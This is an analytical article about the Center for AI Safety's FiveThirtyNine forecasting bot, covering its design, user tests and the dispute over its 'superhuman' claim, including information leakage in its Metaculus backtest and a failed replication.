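# FiveThirtyNine: the Center for AI Safety's forecasting bot and the dispute over its "superhuman" claim

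## The bot released in September 2024: its method and its behaviour in use

FiveThirtyNine was a computer program that estimated the probability of future events. A user could type in "Will China invade Taiwan by 2030?" and within seconds receive a percentage and a short written argument for it. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit that works on the risks of artificial intelligence, put the bot on a public website in September 2024. The bot combined GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main language model, with a news search and a long set of instructions. *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* (Phan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) called it superhuman because it did about as well as the combined forecasts of people on the website Metaculus in a test on 177 past questions. Critics attacked the test within days, mainly arguing that information from after the events had leaked into it. Metaculus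 still distrusted the result in its review of the field, *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), and as of May 2026 its selected top forecasters remained ahead of individual bots.

### Forecasting platforms, scores and tests on the past

Platforms such as Metaculus, Good Judgment Open, Manifold and Polymarket publish questions about future events and ask people to estimate probabilities for them. Each question comes with background, a rule for deciding the answer, and a set of dates. The platforms "resolve" a question when they settle it after the outcome is known. One question from April 2023 was whether SpaceX's Starship rocket would lift off before 1 May. It opened on 17 April and resolved "Yes" three days later.

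The platform continually combines incoming forecasts into a single probability, the crowd forecast, which is hard to beat. Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, cite a Metaculus analysis in which the pool of all forecasters consistently beat pools of only the best five, ten, and so on up to thirty.

The usual measure of success is the Brier score. For one question it is (f − o)², where f is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. The overall score is the average over all the questions, and lower is better. A person who always answers 50% scores 0.25 and has shown no skill.

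The formula rewards honest forecasts. If the true chance of an event is p, a forecaster who states f has an expected score of p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which simplifies to (f − p)² + p(1 − p). The first term is zero when f equals p, so nobody gains by moving a forecast above or below the chance they believe is right. The second term comes from chance, and skill can't reduce it. A Brier score therefore means little on its own. Everyone will score badly on near coin-flips and well on foregone conclusions, so scores can be compared only on the same questions. Some researchers also report accuracy, usually the share of questions on which the forecaster gave the actual outcome a probability above 50%. Accuracy is a cruder measure because it counts 51% and 99% the same.

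Waiting for events is slow, so researchers often test a model on questions that have already resolved while trying to hide the answers from it. They call this retrodiction, or backtesting. They choose questions that resolved after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data is said to contain nothing. They then pick a pretended forecast date for each question and give the model only news articles from before that date. If the articles include any later information, the model may be reading the answer rather than forecasting it.

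### Earlier systems

Two of FiveThirtyNine's makers, Mantas Mazeika and Dan Hendrycks, had helped to build an early test of this kind. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (Zou, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) introduced Autocast, a collection of 6,707 questions from three forecasting tournaments. It included more than 200 gigabytes of news articles sorted by publication date, so that the researchers could show a model only what a reader might have seen at the time. On true-or-false questions, the best model reached 65% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for the human crowd.

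By February 2024 the gap between language models and the crowd was much smaller. Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, at Berkeley, first tested a range of models on 914 recent questions without giving them any news. The best, a version of GPT-4, had a Brier score of 0.208, against 0.149 for the crowd. They then built a system that broke each question into sub-questions, searched news archives, discarded irrelevant articles and summarised the rest. They also fine-tuned a model (trained it further, on a narrower task) on written reasoning that had produced better forecasts than the crowd's on older questions, and combined several forecasts into one. The full system scored 0.179, closing about half of the gap. Its accuracy was 71.5%, against the crowd's 77.0%.

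The system did beat the crowd on a selected 22% of forecasts, which were made early in a question's life, with at least five relevant articles available and a crowd forecast between 30% and 70%. On these it scored 0.240 to the crowd's 0.247, though both scores are barely better than answering 50% every time. It was still the best-documented attempt to match the crowd when the Center announced, a little over six months later, that a far simpler design had done so.

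### The announcement

Long Phan, Andrew Zeng, Mantas Mazeika, Adam Khoja and Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, announced the bot on 8 September 2024. Its name is one number higher than that of FiveThirtyEight, the forecasting site Nate Silver founded, and the announcement opens by contrasting the bot with a prediction of Silver's. Phan and colleagues wrote that Silver, when asked on a podcast how long AI would take to reach superhuman forecasting abilities, had replied "15 or 20 [years]".

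The question is slightly different in the transcript, Conversations with Tyler's *Nate Silver on Risk-takers, Politicians, and Poker Players (Ep. 219)* (2024). Silver had just said that he was less convinced than before that superintelligence was inevitable. The host, the economist Tyler Cowen, answered, "Maybe it's not super," and asked about an AI only as good as one of the psychologist Philip Tetlock's superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. Cowen guessed three to four years, and Silver replied "15 or 20". The loose paraphrase makes Silver sound less sceptical than he was, since a bot that merely equalled one superforecaster would already have proved him wrong. But the Center had compared its bot with a crowd on Metaculus, not with superforecasters, so even a sound result would not quite have done so. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How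 well can large language models predict the future*, Silver later predicted that AI would take 10–15 years to match top human forecasters, while Cowen expected one or two.

The announcement's central claim is that FiveThirtyNine "performs better than experienced human forecasters" and does roughly as well as crowds of them, sometimes better. From this the Center infers that "since crowds are for the most part superhuman, so is FiveThirtyNine." The Center also posted the announcement on the discussion forum LessWrong, as *AI forecasting bots incoming*, with softer wording. That version introduces "an AI forecasting bot", without the word "superhuman", and concludes that FiveThirtyNine is superhuman "in a similar sense". The four-page technical report behind both versions was titled *LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters*.

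Hendrycks went further on X, in a post that Marginal Revolution's *AI prediction markets* (2024) reproduced. He announced a demo of an AI with forecasting ability "at a superhuman level", by which he meant that it equalled people who pool their forecasts. He added, "Consequently I think AI forecasters will soon automate most prediction markets." That would require much more than matching a crowd on one set of questions. Prices in a prediction market move as people with money at stake bring in new information, and a bot that reads the news would have to replace that process too.

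FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* reported that the X thread making the claim received more than half a million views within two days. FutureSearch sells AI forecasting and disclosed that a simple superhuman bot would make much of its work obsolete. The Decoder's *CAIS claims their AI forecaster "FiveThirtyNine" beats human experts* left out some of the announcement's qualifications. It said a study showed the bot surpassing groups of human forecasters, whereas the announcement had said the bot performed roughly the same and sometimes better. The article did repeat several of the limitations that the Center had listed.

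The Center hoped that such bots could help policymakers reduce bias in their decisions, and could estimate the probability of dangers that experts foresee but the public does not, such as China stealing OpenAI's model weights. It suggested that a social media site could show a probability beside a post, and that a news story about SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill then awaiting the governor's decision, could include the chance that he would sign it. Phan and colleagues compared the possible benefit to that of Wikipedia, and hoped that AI companies would quickly build forecasting bots into their leading models. They also stressed that a bot answers in seconds and needs no prize money to keep its forecasts up to date.

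### From question to percentage

FutureSearch, a rival, described the whole system as two GPT-4o prompts with the most basic kind of retrieval, which searches for articles and places their text in the model's prompt. The Center's own description matches this.

The bot first used GPT-4o to turn the user's question into a series of search-engine queries for news and opinion pieces that might be relevant. The program ran the queries, fetched the articles and passed their text back to the model along with the main prompt, which included an instruction to behave like an "AI that is superhuman at forecasting".

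The model then summarised the key facts from the articles and its training. It listed reasons why the answer might be no and why it might be yes, and weighed each by its strength. It was told to allow for negativity and sensationalism in the news when combining these into a tentative probability. The reasoning was that newspapers report threats and quarrels more readily than continuity, so a reader who takes the coverage at face value will overestimate the chance of dramatic events. The model was then prompted to sanity-check the figure and adjust it up or down before giving its final answer. Its answer to "Will Trump win the 2024 US presidential election?" was 52%.

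FiveThirtyNine used GPT-4o without fine-tuning. Any OpenAI customer could use the same model, so anything the bot added had to come from the articles and prompt supplied to it. Users could read the prompt on the website, which made the bot easy to analyse.

One user's question shows how the procedure could go wrong. The user asked whether two teams from California would reach the 2025 finals of the NBA, the American basketball league. This is impossible because the finals are between the winners of the Eastern and Western conferences, and all the Californian teams play in the Western one. FiveThirtyNine gave a probability of 15%. In its written reasoning, it weighed the strength of the other Western teams and some injuries against the leadership and past success of the Lakers and the Warriors, then allowed for news bias because its sources might understate the two teams' chances. The bot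 had followed every step in its prompt more or less sensibly, but no step required it to check whether the event was possible.

### What users found

Because the website was free and open to all, people began testing the bot at once. A computational physicist, who cautioned that forecasting was outside their field, ran the most systematic trials in the week after the release. To find out how much the articles and the special prompt contributed, the physicist removed them one after the other. The physicist first gave ordinary ChatGPT the special prompt without any articles, then replaced that prompt with a plain request for a detailed analysis and a probability, and finally asked for only a number.

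| Version | China invades Taiwan by 2030 | China lands on the Moon before 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| FiveThirtyNine, complete | 18% | 85% |
| Special prompt, no articles | 20% | 70% |
| Plain request with analysis | 35% | 85% |
| Plain request, number only | 30% | 80% |

The prompt apparently changed the Taiwan forecast a lot, while the articles barely affected it. On the Moon landing, the complete bot gave exactly the same forecast as the plain request. The physicist concluded that it was hard to tell whether the additions added much to what GPT-4o already did. If they generally added little, that would be awkward for the Center, because Halawi and colleagues had found that unaided models of the GPT-4 generation were much less accurate than the crowd.

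However, two questions with one run in each condition cannot settle this. The bot's answers also varied when it was asked the same question repeatedly. Asked five times whether Iran would have a nuclear weapon before 2030, it gave 30% four times and 33% once, but for 2090 the five answers were 30%, 30%, 40%, 40% and 60%. A gap of fifteen points between two single runs may therefore be noise. Retrieval would also probably help more with questions about the next few weeks or months, which this trial did not include, than with a question such as whether there will be a Moon landing by 2050. The trial measured whether the answers were similar, not whether they were accurate.

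Checks for coherence are more reliable because they do not require waiting for the outcome. If Iran acquires a bomb before 2030, it has also acquired one before 2040, so the probability for the later deadline cannot be lower. A LessWrong user got 35% for 2030, then 30% for both 2040 and 2050. Another user defended the bot, arguing that tighter regulation or a peace agreement in the 2030s might reduce the danger. That would make the probability rise more slowly, but it could not make it fall unless the question is read as being about whether Iran still has the weapon at the later date. The physicist, who had asked the question at ten-year intervals, ruled out that reading by asking whether Iran would *ever have possessed* nuclear weapons, and got much the same results, including no increase between 2070 and 2080 and a dip at 2090.

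Scott Alexander's *Mantic Monday 9/16/24* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024) reports a similar failure with quantities. Alexander asked for the chance that Próspera, a small, privately governed zone in Honduras, would have at least 1,000 inhabitants in 2027. FiveThirtyNine cited several articles and answered 35%, which he thought reasonable. He then asked about 100,000 inhabitants in 2028, and the bot again answered 35%. It had not looked up Próspera's current population or growth rate, where most human forecasters would start, so it had little basis for distinguishing the two thresholds.

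The physicist's other trials gave similar results. The bot gave a 15% chance that nuclear power would be the largest source of American electricity by 2028, after weighing articles for and against nuclear energy. When the physicist instead told ChatGPT to estimate current output, planned construction and retirements before answering, it gave 2%. The physicist thought even this was too high, since a reactor takes about seven years to build. For the 100-metre sprint, where Usain Bolt's record is 9.58 seconds, FiveThirtyNine gave a time below 7 seconds by 2030 about ten times the probability of one below 8 seconds. It gave a probability of one in 100,000 to a time below a tenth of a second, which would require running faster than a supersonic jet.

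The bot also got some things right. It recognised that Queen Elizabeth II was dead and could not live to 100, and it gave Bigfoot a suitably tiny probability. When the physicist turned questions into their opposites, the percentages flipped as they should, to within about five points. The physicist guessed that FiveThirtyNine mostly gathered predictions people had already made, in the articles or in GPT-4o's training data, and did little modelling of its own. For example, it might turn an expert's "almost certainly not" into 5%, and some articles quote betting odds. This is only a guess, but it fits the pattern well enough, because the bot gave decent answers where many people had written about a question and odd ones where the answer depended on a calculation that no journalist had made.

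These failures count less against the claim of crowd-level forecasting than they may seem to. Users looked for questions that would trip the bot up, and forecasting platforms rarely carry questions about sprints at the speed of a jet. The Brier score also penalises moderate errors lightly. Giving 15% to something impossible incurs a penalty of only 0.0225, so a bot could make the basketball mistake fairly often and still have a respectable average. The 35% for a Próspera of 100,000 people is more serious. If the event does not happen, the penalty is 0.1225, nearly as large as the crowd's average of 0.149 in Halawi and colleagues' test. The trials do show that the bot lacked some ordinary habits of good forecasters, but only a proper test could show whether this made its forecasts on real questions worse.

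Alexander headed his verdict "Probably No Superintelligent Forecaster Yet", though he praised the team for giving the public what was, as far as he knew, the first high-quality AI forecaster free to use. (He did change his mind about the technology in time: Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* dates from 2026 and concerns much later systems.)

### The limitations the authors listed

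Phan and colleagues had anticipated several of these faults. They wrote in their announcement that the bot's probabilities "are not always completely consistent", and that the same is true of prediction markets. They also wrote that FiveThirtyNine could not reject an invalid question and would produce a forecast anyway. For example, it gave the physicist a 70% chance that Australia's president would be re-elected, although Australia has no president.

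They also conceded that the bot did poorly on recent events and on questions about to resolve. GPT-4o's training had ended while Joe Biden was still running for re-election, so the model treated him as a candidate unless the articles corrected it. Even with articles from after the Democratic convention, the bot gave Kamala Harris only a 75% chance of becoming the nominee, though she had already been nominated. Alexander ran into a related problem when FiveThirtyNine, after much discussion of Biden's age, put the chance that he would still be president in October 2025 at 55%. Alexander first blamed the knowledge cutoff, but when he changed the date to 2029, the bot mentioned that Biden had dropped out. He suspected that the model had confused his question with the more familiar one of whether Biden was too old to stay in office.

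This last limitation is an important concession because many questions on forecasting platforms have near deadlines. In the collection that Halawi and colleagues assembled, the average question took 42 days to resolve. The physicist asked the bot ten such near-deadline questions on 16 September 2024, and several of its answers were far from the platforms' forecasts.

The rest of the list concerns coverage and use. The bot lacked information on topics discussed only on X. The Center had not designed it for personal questions or tested it on financial markets. People may trust a machine's forecasts too readily, forecasts can be self-fulfilling, and focusing on likely outcomes can lead people to neglect unlikely disasters. The list omits the bot's trouble with quantities and very small probabilities. That trouble, seen in the Próspera and sprint record examples, seems a more basic defect in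 a forecaster than those listed.

The bot's developers explained that they used "superhuman" to mean about as accurate as a crowd of forecasters, not better than humans in every respect. They compared the bot to programs that classify pictures, which researchers call superhuman on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, even though specially altered images can still fool them.

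## The Metaculus test and the meaning of "superhuman"

The Center based its claim that its bot was superhuman on one retrodiction test, which Phan, Khoja, Mazeika and Hendrycks described in their technical report, *LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters*.

The Center took 177 Metaculus questions that had resolved after October 2023, the stated end of GPT-4o's training data. The bot searched for articles as usual, but the Center used the search engine's date setting to exclude anything published after the simulated forecast date. It then compared the bot's probabilities with the crowd forecast. According to the report, as quoted by a reader under *AI forecasting bots incoming*, the bot and the crowd had "access to the same amount of recent information". The Center also tested a competing system's prompt, which was less accurate.

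The bot answered every question five times, and the Center averaged the scores of the five answers. The report's brief description of this ("we sample 5 forecasts") led some readers to think the Center had picked five human forecasts per question, in which case the bot would have beaten only an average Metaculus user. FutureSearch published this reading as a criticism but withdrew it on 12 September 2024, after a commenter pointed out that Metaculus already provides the crowd forecast, so nobody would need to sample users.

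### The choice of questions

It was harder to find out how the Center chose these 177 questions. Critics learned only from the comments under a Manifold market that each question needed at least 20 forecasters. Users of that market were betting on whether anyone would find substantive problems with the Center's claim. The computational physicist who had tried the bot thought 20 forecasters were too few for a crowd's advantage to appear, particularly if some of them never updated their forecasts. This worry seems minor, because 20 was only the minimum and, according to Metaculus' *FAQ*, the crowd forecast is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, which limits the harm from stale ones.

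The small number of questions is a bigger weakness. The Center used only 177, while Halawi and colleagues had used 914 and the Autocast collection contains 6,707. With so few questions, it matters a good deal how the Center narrowed down the list, and its minimum number of forecasters explains only part of the selection.

Phan and colleagues described just one of the 177 questions in their announcement: whether Israel would carry out an attack on Iran before 1 May 2024. They wrote that "This event did not occur." But Israel had struck deep inside Iran, near Isfahan, on 19 April, as RUSI, a British defence think tank, recounted a week later in *Why Iran may accelerate its nuclear program* (2024).

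The discrepancy probably arose because the Center's summary left out the word "deadly". Metaculus' *Will Israel carry out a deadly attack within Iran before May 1, 2024?* has the same deadline and resolved "No". An earlier Metaculus question, *Will Israel carry out and explicitly acknowledge a deadly attack on Iran before 2024?*, required at least five Iranian deaths and an attack that Israel either acknowledged or made no attempt to hide. The Center therefore seems to have graded the question correctly but summarised it wrongly. Even a perfect forecaster would have lost points if given the summary instead of the original wording, but nothing suggests that the bot received the summary.

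The 188-member crowd on this question forecast 1%, so its Brier penalty was 0.0001. A broader question, Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 October 2024, will the Israeli Defense Forces (IDF) execute a military strike …*, counted any Israeli military strike on Iranian territory. It closed "Yes" the same night with its crowd at 61%, a penalty of 0.15. A small difference in a question's wording can change the penalty a great deal.

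### A gap of one question

The Center reported an accuracy of 87.7% ± 1.4 for the bot and 87.0% for the crowd. If accuracy means the share of questions predicted correctly, the crowd got 154 of the 177 right and the bot averaged about 155 over its five runs.

When a LessWrong reader asked what "accuracy" meant, the only answer was another reader's guess that it was the average probability given to the outcomes that occurred. If that guess is right, the percentages could not be converted into numbers of questions forecast correctly.

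A difference of one question in 177 could easily be luck. The standard error of a single accuracy figure is √(0.87 × 0.13 / 177), or about 2.5 percentage points. Phan and colleagues did not explain the ± 1.4 in their announcement, but it is too small to cover the chance variation in which questions were asked. Some of that variation cancels out because the bot and the crowd answered the same questions, so their scores can differ only on questions where they leaned opposite ways. If there were eleven of those, for instance, the bot got six right and the crowd five. That result is compatible with the bot being slightly better than the crowd, and also with it being two or three points worse.

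Accuracy is also a poor measure of probabilities. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) accepts it as a sanity check but never as the main measure on yes-or-no questions, because it gives forecasters no reason to report the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has a 60% chance. Any answer above 50% has the same 60% chance of counting as right, so the forecaster may as well say 100%. Under the Brier score, answering 60% has an expected penalty of 0.24, compared with 0.40 for answering 100%. A bot like FiveThirtyNine, which gave its users percentages, could therefore match the crowd's accuracy even if its percentages were much worse.

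### Platt scaling

According to FutureSearch, the bot beat the crowd only after the Center had post-processed its forecasts. The method was Platt scaling, a correction that passes every forecast through the same fitted curve. A forecast p becomes

p′ = 1 / (1 + e^−(a · ln(p/(1 − p)) + b))

where a and b are two numbers chosen so that a set of forecasts fits the known outcomes as well as possible. The formula is easier to follow in odds, p/(1 − p). It raises the odds to the power a, which pushes forecasts away from 50% if a is above 1, and multiplies them by e^b, which shifts all forecasts towards yes or towards no.

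If a = 1.5 and b = 0, a forecast of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, is corrected to odds of 8 to 1 (4 to the power 1.5), or 89%. Likewise, 20% becomes 11%, and 50% doesn't change. If the event happens, the penalty on the 80% forecast falls from 0.04 to 0.012, and if it doesn't, the penalty rises from 0.64 to 0.79. The correction therefore lowers the average penalty only if events that the bot puts at 80% happen more than about 84% of the time. Scaling helped FiveThirtyNine, which suggests that its raw percentages were somewhat too close to 50%, too far from it, or skewed towards one answer.

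Phan and colleagues did not mention the scaling in their announcement, but it matters which questions the Center used to fit the curve. The correction is a legitimate part of the bot if the Center fitted it on other, older questions. Fitting it on the same 177 would have used the answers to the test questions and inflated the bot's measured accuracy. The inflation would be slight because the curve has only two adjustable numbers, but the Center itself described the bot as roughly level with the crowd, so even a slight inflation could account for the bot's whole lead.

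FutureSearch asked whether the bot would still have won if the Center had adjusted the human forecasts in the same way. A crowd would probably benefit from the adjustment. If many people each hold a different piece of evidence for an event, and each says 70%, their combined evidence would justify a higher figure, but the median stays at 70%. A crowd forecast can therefore be too close to 50% even if every member is sensible, and a fitted curve would correct that. Comparing a corrected bot with an uncorrected crowd may show that the bot's final numbers were more useful, but not that it had any information the crowd lacked.

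The Center also put its own bot at a disadvantage by scoring the five answers to each question separately and averaging the penalties. That average equals the penalty for the mean of the five answers plus their variance, so inconsistency raised the bot's penalty. The five answers that the physicist got about an Iranian bomb by 2090 ranged from 30% to 60% and had a variance of 0.012. Averaging them into one forecast would have cut the penalty by that much. This would have been fair, since the crowd forecast is also pooled. But the physicist's five answers for 2030 barely differed, so the gain might have been small.

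The ranking of bot and crowd thus depends on processing choices that have little to do with forecasting skill. The questions were also fairly easy. The crowd's accuracy was 87.0%, well above the 77.0% Halawi and colleagues found for the crowd on their questions, so many of the 177 outcomes were probably almost certain in advance. Such questions hardly affect an average Brier score. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 coin-flip questions and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts all the rare events perfectly but guesses at the coin-flips scores 0.125. A forecaster with no insight into the rare events who improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the coin-flips gets a better score, about 0.10. A limited number of contested questions probably decided the result of the Center's test too, so the effective sample was smaller than 177.

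### Is a crowd superhuman?

Even if the test had firmly established that FiveThirtyNine matched the Metaculus crowd, people could still dispute whether that made it "superhuman." The Center's argument works only if the crowd is itself superhuman, which is reasonable if the word means better than almost any single person. Metaculus describes its crowd forecast as often better than any individual predictor.

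FutureSearch proposed a stricter definition, under which a superhuman forecaster must consistently beat the crowd on a large enough number of randomly selected questions from a high-quality platform, and one that only matches the crowd is human-level. By this standard, FiveThirtyNine is human-level if the Center's figures are taken at face value.

One commenter found the bar unfairly high, since the crowd's forecasts are routinely superhuman. FutureSearch agreed that it was high but replied that a few especially keen and clever people perform at roughly the crowd's level, depending on how one measures it. If so, a bot that matches the crowd has not exceeded what a human can do. Another commenter suggested that the crowd beats individuals partly because recent forecasts get extra weight, which keeps it up to date. A program that reads the news whenever someone asks it a question gets that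 advantage automatically, but most people wouldn't call being up to date superhuman judgement.

The disagreement over whether a bot must beat the crowd or only match it matters less than FutureSearch's other conditions. Either way, the test needs many randomly selected questions. The Center used 177, chosen by a rule it only partly disclosed.

FutureSearch had a declared commercial interest in the answer, and it based its view of the field partly on its own evaluations, which it called preliminary. But it conceded more than the title of its piece suggests, because it was fairly confident that AI could already forecast better than average or even experienced people, which is the first half of the Center's claim. It denied that any autonomous system was likely to be nearly as accurate as the crowd or the top 2% of Metaculus forecasters.

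FutureSearch had also found far weaker standards elsewhere. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, compared a group of language models with a human crowd on 31 questions and treated Brier scores within 0.081 of each other as equivalent. The human crowd scored 0.19, so a forecaster who answered 50% to every question, and therefore scored 0.25, would have counted as equivalent to it. Astral Codex Ten summed up this part of the critique as a complaint about "finicky definitions" that let mediocre AIs qualify as above human level. That complaint doesn't fit the Center well, because matching the Metaculus crowd is a demanding standard. The problem was the evidence that the bot had met it.

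The Center's comparison with ImageNet classifiers has a similar problem, since it supports calling a system "superhuman" only on a particular set of test items. Paleka and colleagues doubt that forecasting tests deserve even as much trust as ImageNet. Although ImageNet has an odd surplus of dog breeds, models trained on it learn visual features that are useful elsewhere. The researchers see little evidence that a good score on the existing forecasting benchmarks carries over in the same way.

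A bot can also match the crowd by copying its forecasts, which are public and may turn up in the bot's search, either directly or in an article that quotes them. Phan and colleagues wrote that the crowd had arrived at its probabilities "independently", but the comparison also requires the bot's forecasts to be independent of the crowd's. Human forecasters can see the crowd's figure too, though they have an incentive to improve on it. Paleka and colleagues therefore suggest measuring a bot's edge over the crowd, in which case testers could even give it the crowd's past forecasts.

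The crowd is also not the highest human standard. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) tested newer models on 464 Metaculus questions. The best models had Brier scores that "ostensibly" surpassed the crowd's but did significantly worse than a group of experts. A model could therefore pass the Center's test and still forecast less accurately than experts.

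*Predictions on AI (2026–2060)* (Ren and Khoja, 2025), which shares an author with the technical report, later used a stricter standard. Published in December 2025, it put a 60% probability on AIs meaningfully outperforming most trained humans at geopolitical forecasting by the end of November 2026. To count, an AI had to outperform superforecasters working without AI help, or achieve a lower Brier score than a well-regarded platform on "a representative set of questions".

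## Leaked information, the failed replication and the authors' replies

The Center's comparison was fair only if the bot had no more information than the crowd. To ensure this, Phan and colleagues relied on the search engine's date setting and on GPT-4o's stated knowledge cutoff of October 2023. Within days, readers on LessWrong, Manifold and X found reasons to distrust both.

### Pages that change after publication

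Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, tested the date setting and posted the result under *AI forecasting bots incoming*. For his first search, he took the Center's own example and searched Google for "Israel attack on Iran", limiting results to pages from before 1 October 2023. The top result was dated 11 August 2022, but its text included news from 19 April 2024, the day of the Israeli strike near Isfahan. Publishers often update a page without changing its date, so a bot reading this page to make a forecast as of 2023 would have seen news from 2024.

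Habryka then looked at the Center's code. To date an article, the program first checked for a publication date in the page's metadata tags. On this page the tag also gave August 2022, so as far as he could tell, the program would have passed the whole text to the bot.

He later corrected himself after a comment on Manifold by a user called AdamK, evidently the co-author Adam Khoja, prompted him to reread the code. He confirmed that it also checked for tags showing when a page was last updated. He guessed that these tags were unreliable, but granted that the Center had at least tried. FutureSearch still counted leakage among the main problems with the test, because the check seemed to depend on Google's indexing and on a script that searches a page for text resembling a date. Both could miss a change that the publisher didn't record.

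Paleka and colleagues say the Center also used a filter to discard articles that obviously contained information from after the forecast date. Some leaks will get past any such filter, but the researchers also point out that it can inflate a bot's score when it works. Suppose a newspaper reports in March that a minister will stay in office, then adds a line in May saying that she has resigned. The May line makes the filter discard the whole page, including the misleading March report. People forecasting in March had to contend with that report, but the bot never sees it. Reports that proved right presumably need fewer corrections, so more of them would get through the filter.

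Paleka and colleagues found a page like Habryka's when they searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese organisation that won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and restricted the results to January–September of that year. One result, dated 14 January, highlighted the prize, which the Nobel committee announced in October. Sometimes the article itself has not changed, but later news appears beside it in a sidebar, an advertisement or the readers' comments. The writer Gwern Branwen, who called Google's date search "basically completely busted", suspected that Google was also dropping genuinely old pages from its index. If so, wrongly dated pages would make up a growing share of those that remain.

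All this shows that leaks were possible, and probably that some occurred, but not how many of the 177 questions they affected. Leaked news also does not always improve a forecast. The Metaculus question behind the Center's example asked about a *deadly* attack and resolved "No" despite the April strike. A bot that had read about the strike might have moved towards "Yes" and lost points.

### Search results shaped by later events

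Branwen thought the test would leak even if every article were an exact copy from before the forecast date, because search engines rank old articles using current information. If Israel attacks Iran, articles that predicted the attack gain readers and standing, while those that predicted otherwise fall in the search results or disappear. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *AI forecasting bots incoming* suggested that after Israel invaded Lebanon, new articles might link to old ones that had speculated about an invasion, which would raise the old articles in the rankings.

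This could matter a good deal for a bot like FiveThirtyNine, which listed reasons for and against an event from the articles it found and weighed them. If most of the top results argued for the outcome that later occurred, the bot would have more and better reasons to predict it. A filter would not remove these articles, because no single one reveals the outcome.

Paleka and colleagues looked for signs of this. A search for "jan 6" limited to results from before 2020 returned pages about American politics, although the date became widely associated with politics only with the 2021 attack on the Capitol. One result was misdated. Another explained how the Electoral College works, which they considered relevant to the search only because of what happened later. A search for "wuhan" limited to results from before December 2018 prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became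 world-famous during the pandemic.

They present such cases as strong hypotheses, but the first is less clear than it looks, because Congress was already counting electoral votes on 6 January long before 2021. The searches were also much vaguer than a typical forecasting question. But the mechanism is hard to doubt, because Google uses its current ranking system even when a search is limited to results from 2022. The known remedies are to rank pages by simple word counts or with language models older than the forecast date, and both would probably find worse articles.

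When the computational physicist tried out the bot, the articles hardly changed its answers about the future. The physicist reasoned that if articles made the bot as good as the crowd on past questions, it might be because they contained hints of what came next. This suspicion is sensible, but the trials were too small to give it much support.

### What GPT-4o already knew

The other safeguard was GPT-4o's knowledge cutoff. Danny Halawi, lead author of the Berkeley study from February 2024, objected on X that the model had information about Mike Johnson replacing Kevin McCarthy as Speaker of the House of Representatives. That happened in late October 2023, and Halawi added that the Metaculus dataset included a question about it.

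On its own, this is weak evidence of a wrong cutoff, because "up to October 2023" gives no day and might well include the end of the month. If Halawi meant that the Johnson question was one of the 177, the bot had the answer to at least one of them in memory, and its whole lead over the crowd may have been only about one question.

An event from November would be better evidence. Astral Codex Ten reported that commenters, especially the AI researcher Neel Nanda, had found that GPT-4o apparently had information about an earthquake that month. The strength of this evidence depends on how they worded their questions, since earthquakes are frequent and a leading question can produce a correct answer by chance.

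Paleka and colleagues ran a more careful probe on the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. They asked when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping in 2023, and the model answered that there was no public record of a meeting. They then told the model that its knowledge ran to November 2023 and asked again. This time it gave the correct date and place, 15 November in San Francisco. The governments had announced the meeting only on 8 November. However, the press was already discussing a possible visit by Xi in October, and the researchers acknowledge that the model could have guessed the most likely date.

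Even with that caveat, the probe shows that a model's denial is weak evidence that it has no information about an event, so testers can't check a cutoff just by asking about later events. Developers publish cutoff dates to warn users that answers about later events may be unreliable, and don't guarantee that the training data contains nothing newer. The date may cover only the main round of training, while the examples of preferred answers that developers use to refine a model can come from months later. Paleka and colleagues therefore recommend leaving a gap of a few months between the stated cutoff and the first test question, but the Center's test began right at the stated cutoff.

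They also describe a kind of leakage in which the fact that a question has resolved reveals its answer, without help from articles or memory. Suppose someone tests a forecaster in 2025 on whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the question has already resolved, the answer must be no. Similarly, if a question about whether an event will happen before 2036 has resolved by 2024, the event has almost certainly happened. At least 3.8% of the questions in Halawi's own earlier study had resolved early like this. A bot can exploit the pattern only if it infers that the questions have already resolved, and there is no evidence that FiveThirtyNine did.

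### How much leakage it would take

Paleka and colleagues concede that they have no proof that any of these faults raised the published scores. If the bot would have got 80% of the questions right without leaks, then leaks would have had to reveal the answers to more than a third of them to raise its accuracy to the reported 87.7%. This assumes that the leaks were spread evenly over easy and hard questions. Leaking a share L of the answers would then give an accuracy of L + 0.8(1 − L), which reaches 87.7% when L is about 0.38.

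If the leaks fell only on questions that the bot would otherwise have missed, 14 of the 177 would have been enough. That is an extreme case, but leaks are probably more common on questions with surprising outcomes, because journalists update a page when something unexpected happens. So a few leaks could easily have put a bot that was level with the crowd ahead of it. To hide a large deficit, leaks would have had to be common or concentrated on questions that the bot would otherwise have missed.

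### Halawi's replication

Besides pointing out possible leaks, Halawi ran the Center's code, with its models, prompts and retrieval, on 324 other questions that had all opened after November 2023. The bot's Brier score was 0.195 and the crowd's was 0.141.

On LessWrong, one reader thought a score of 0.195 was so bad that someone else should check the method before anyone trusted it. Another replied that the score was not terrible, since Manifold describes its own score of 0.17 as "very good". But scores from different sets of questions can't be compared directly because, as a third reader pointed out, a site can improve its average just by asking more questions about rolls of a twenty-sided die.

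On the same questions, the bot trailed the crowd by 0.054 and beat someone who always answers 50% by 0.055. It therefore improved on that baseline by about half as much as the crowd did.

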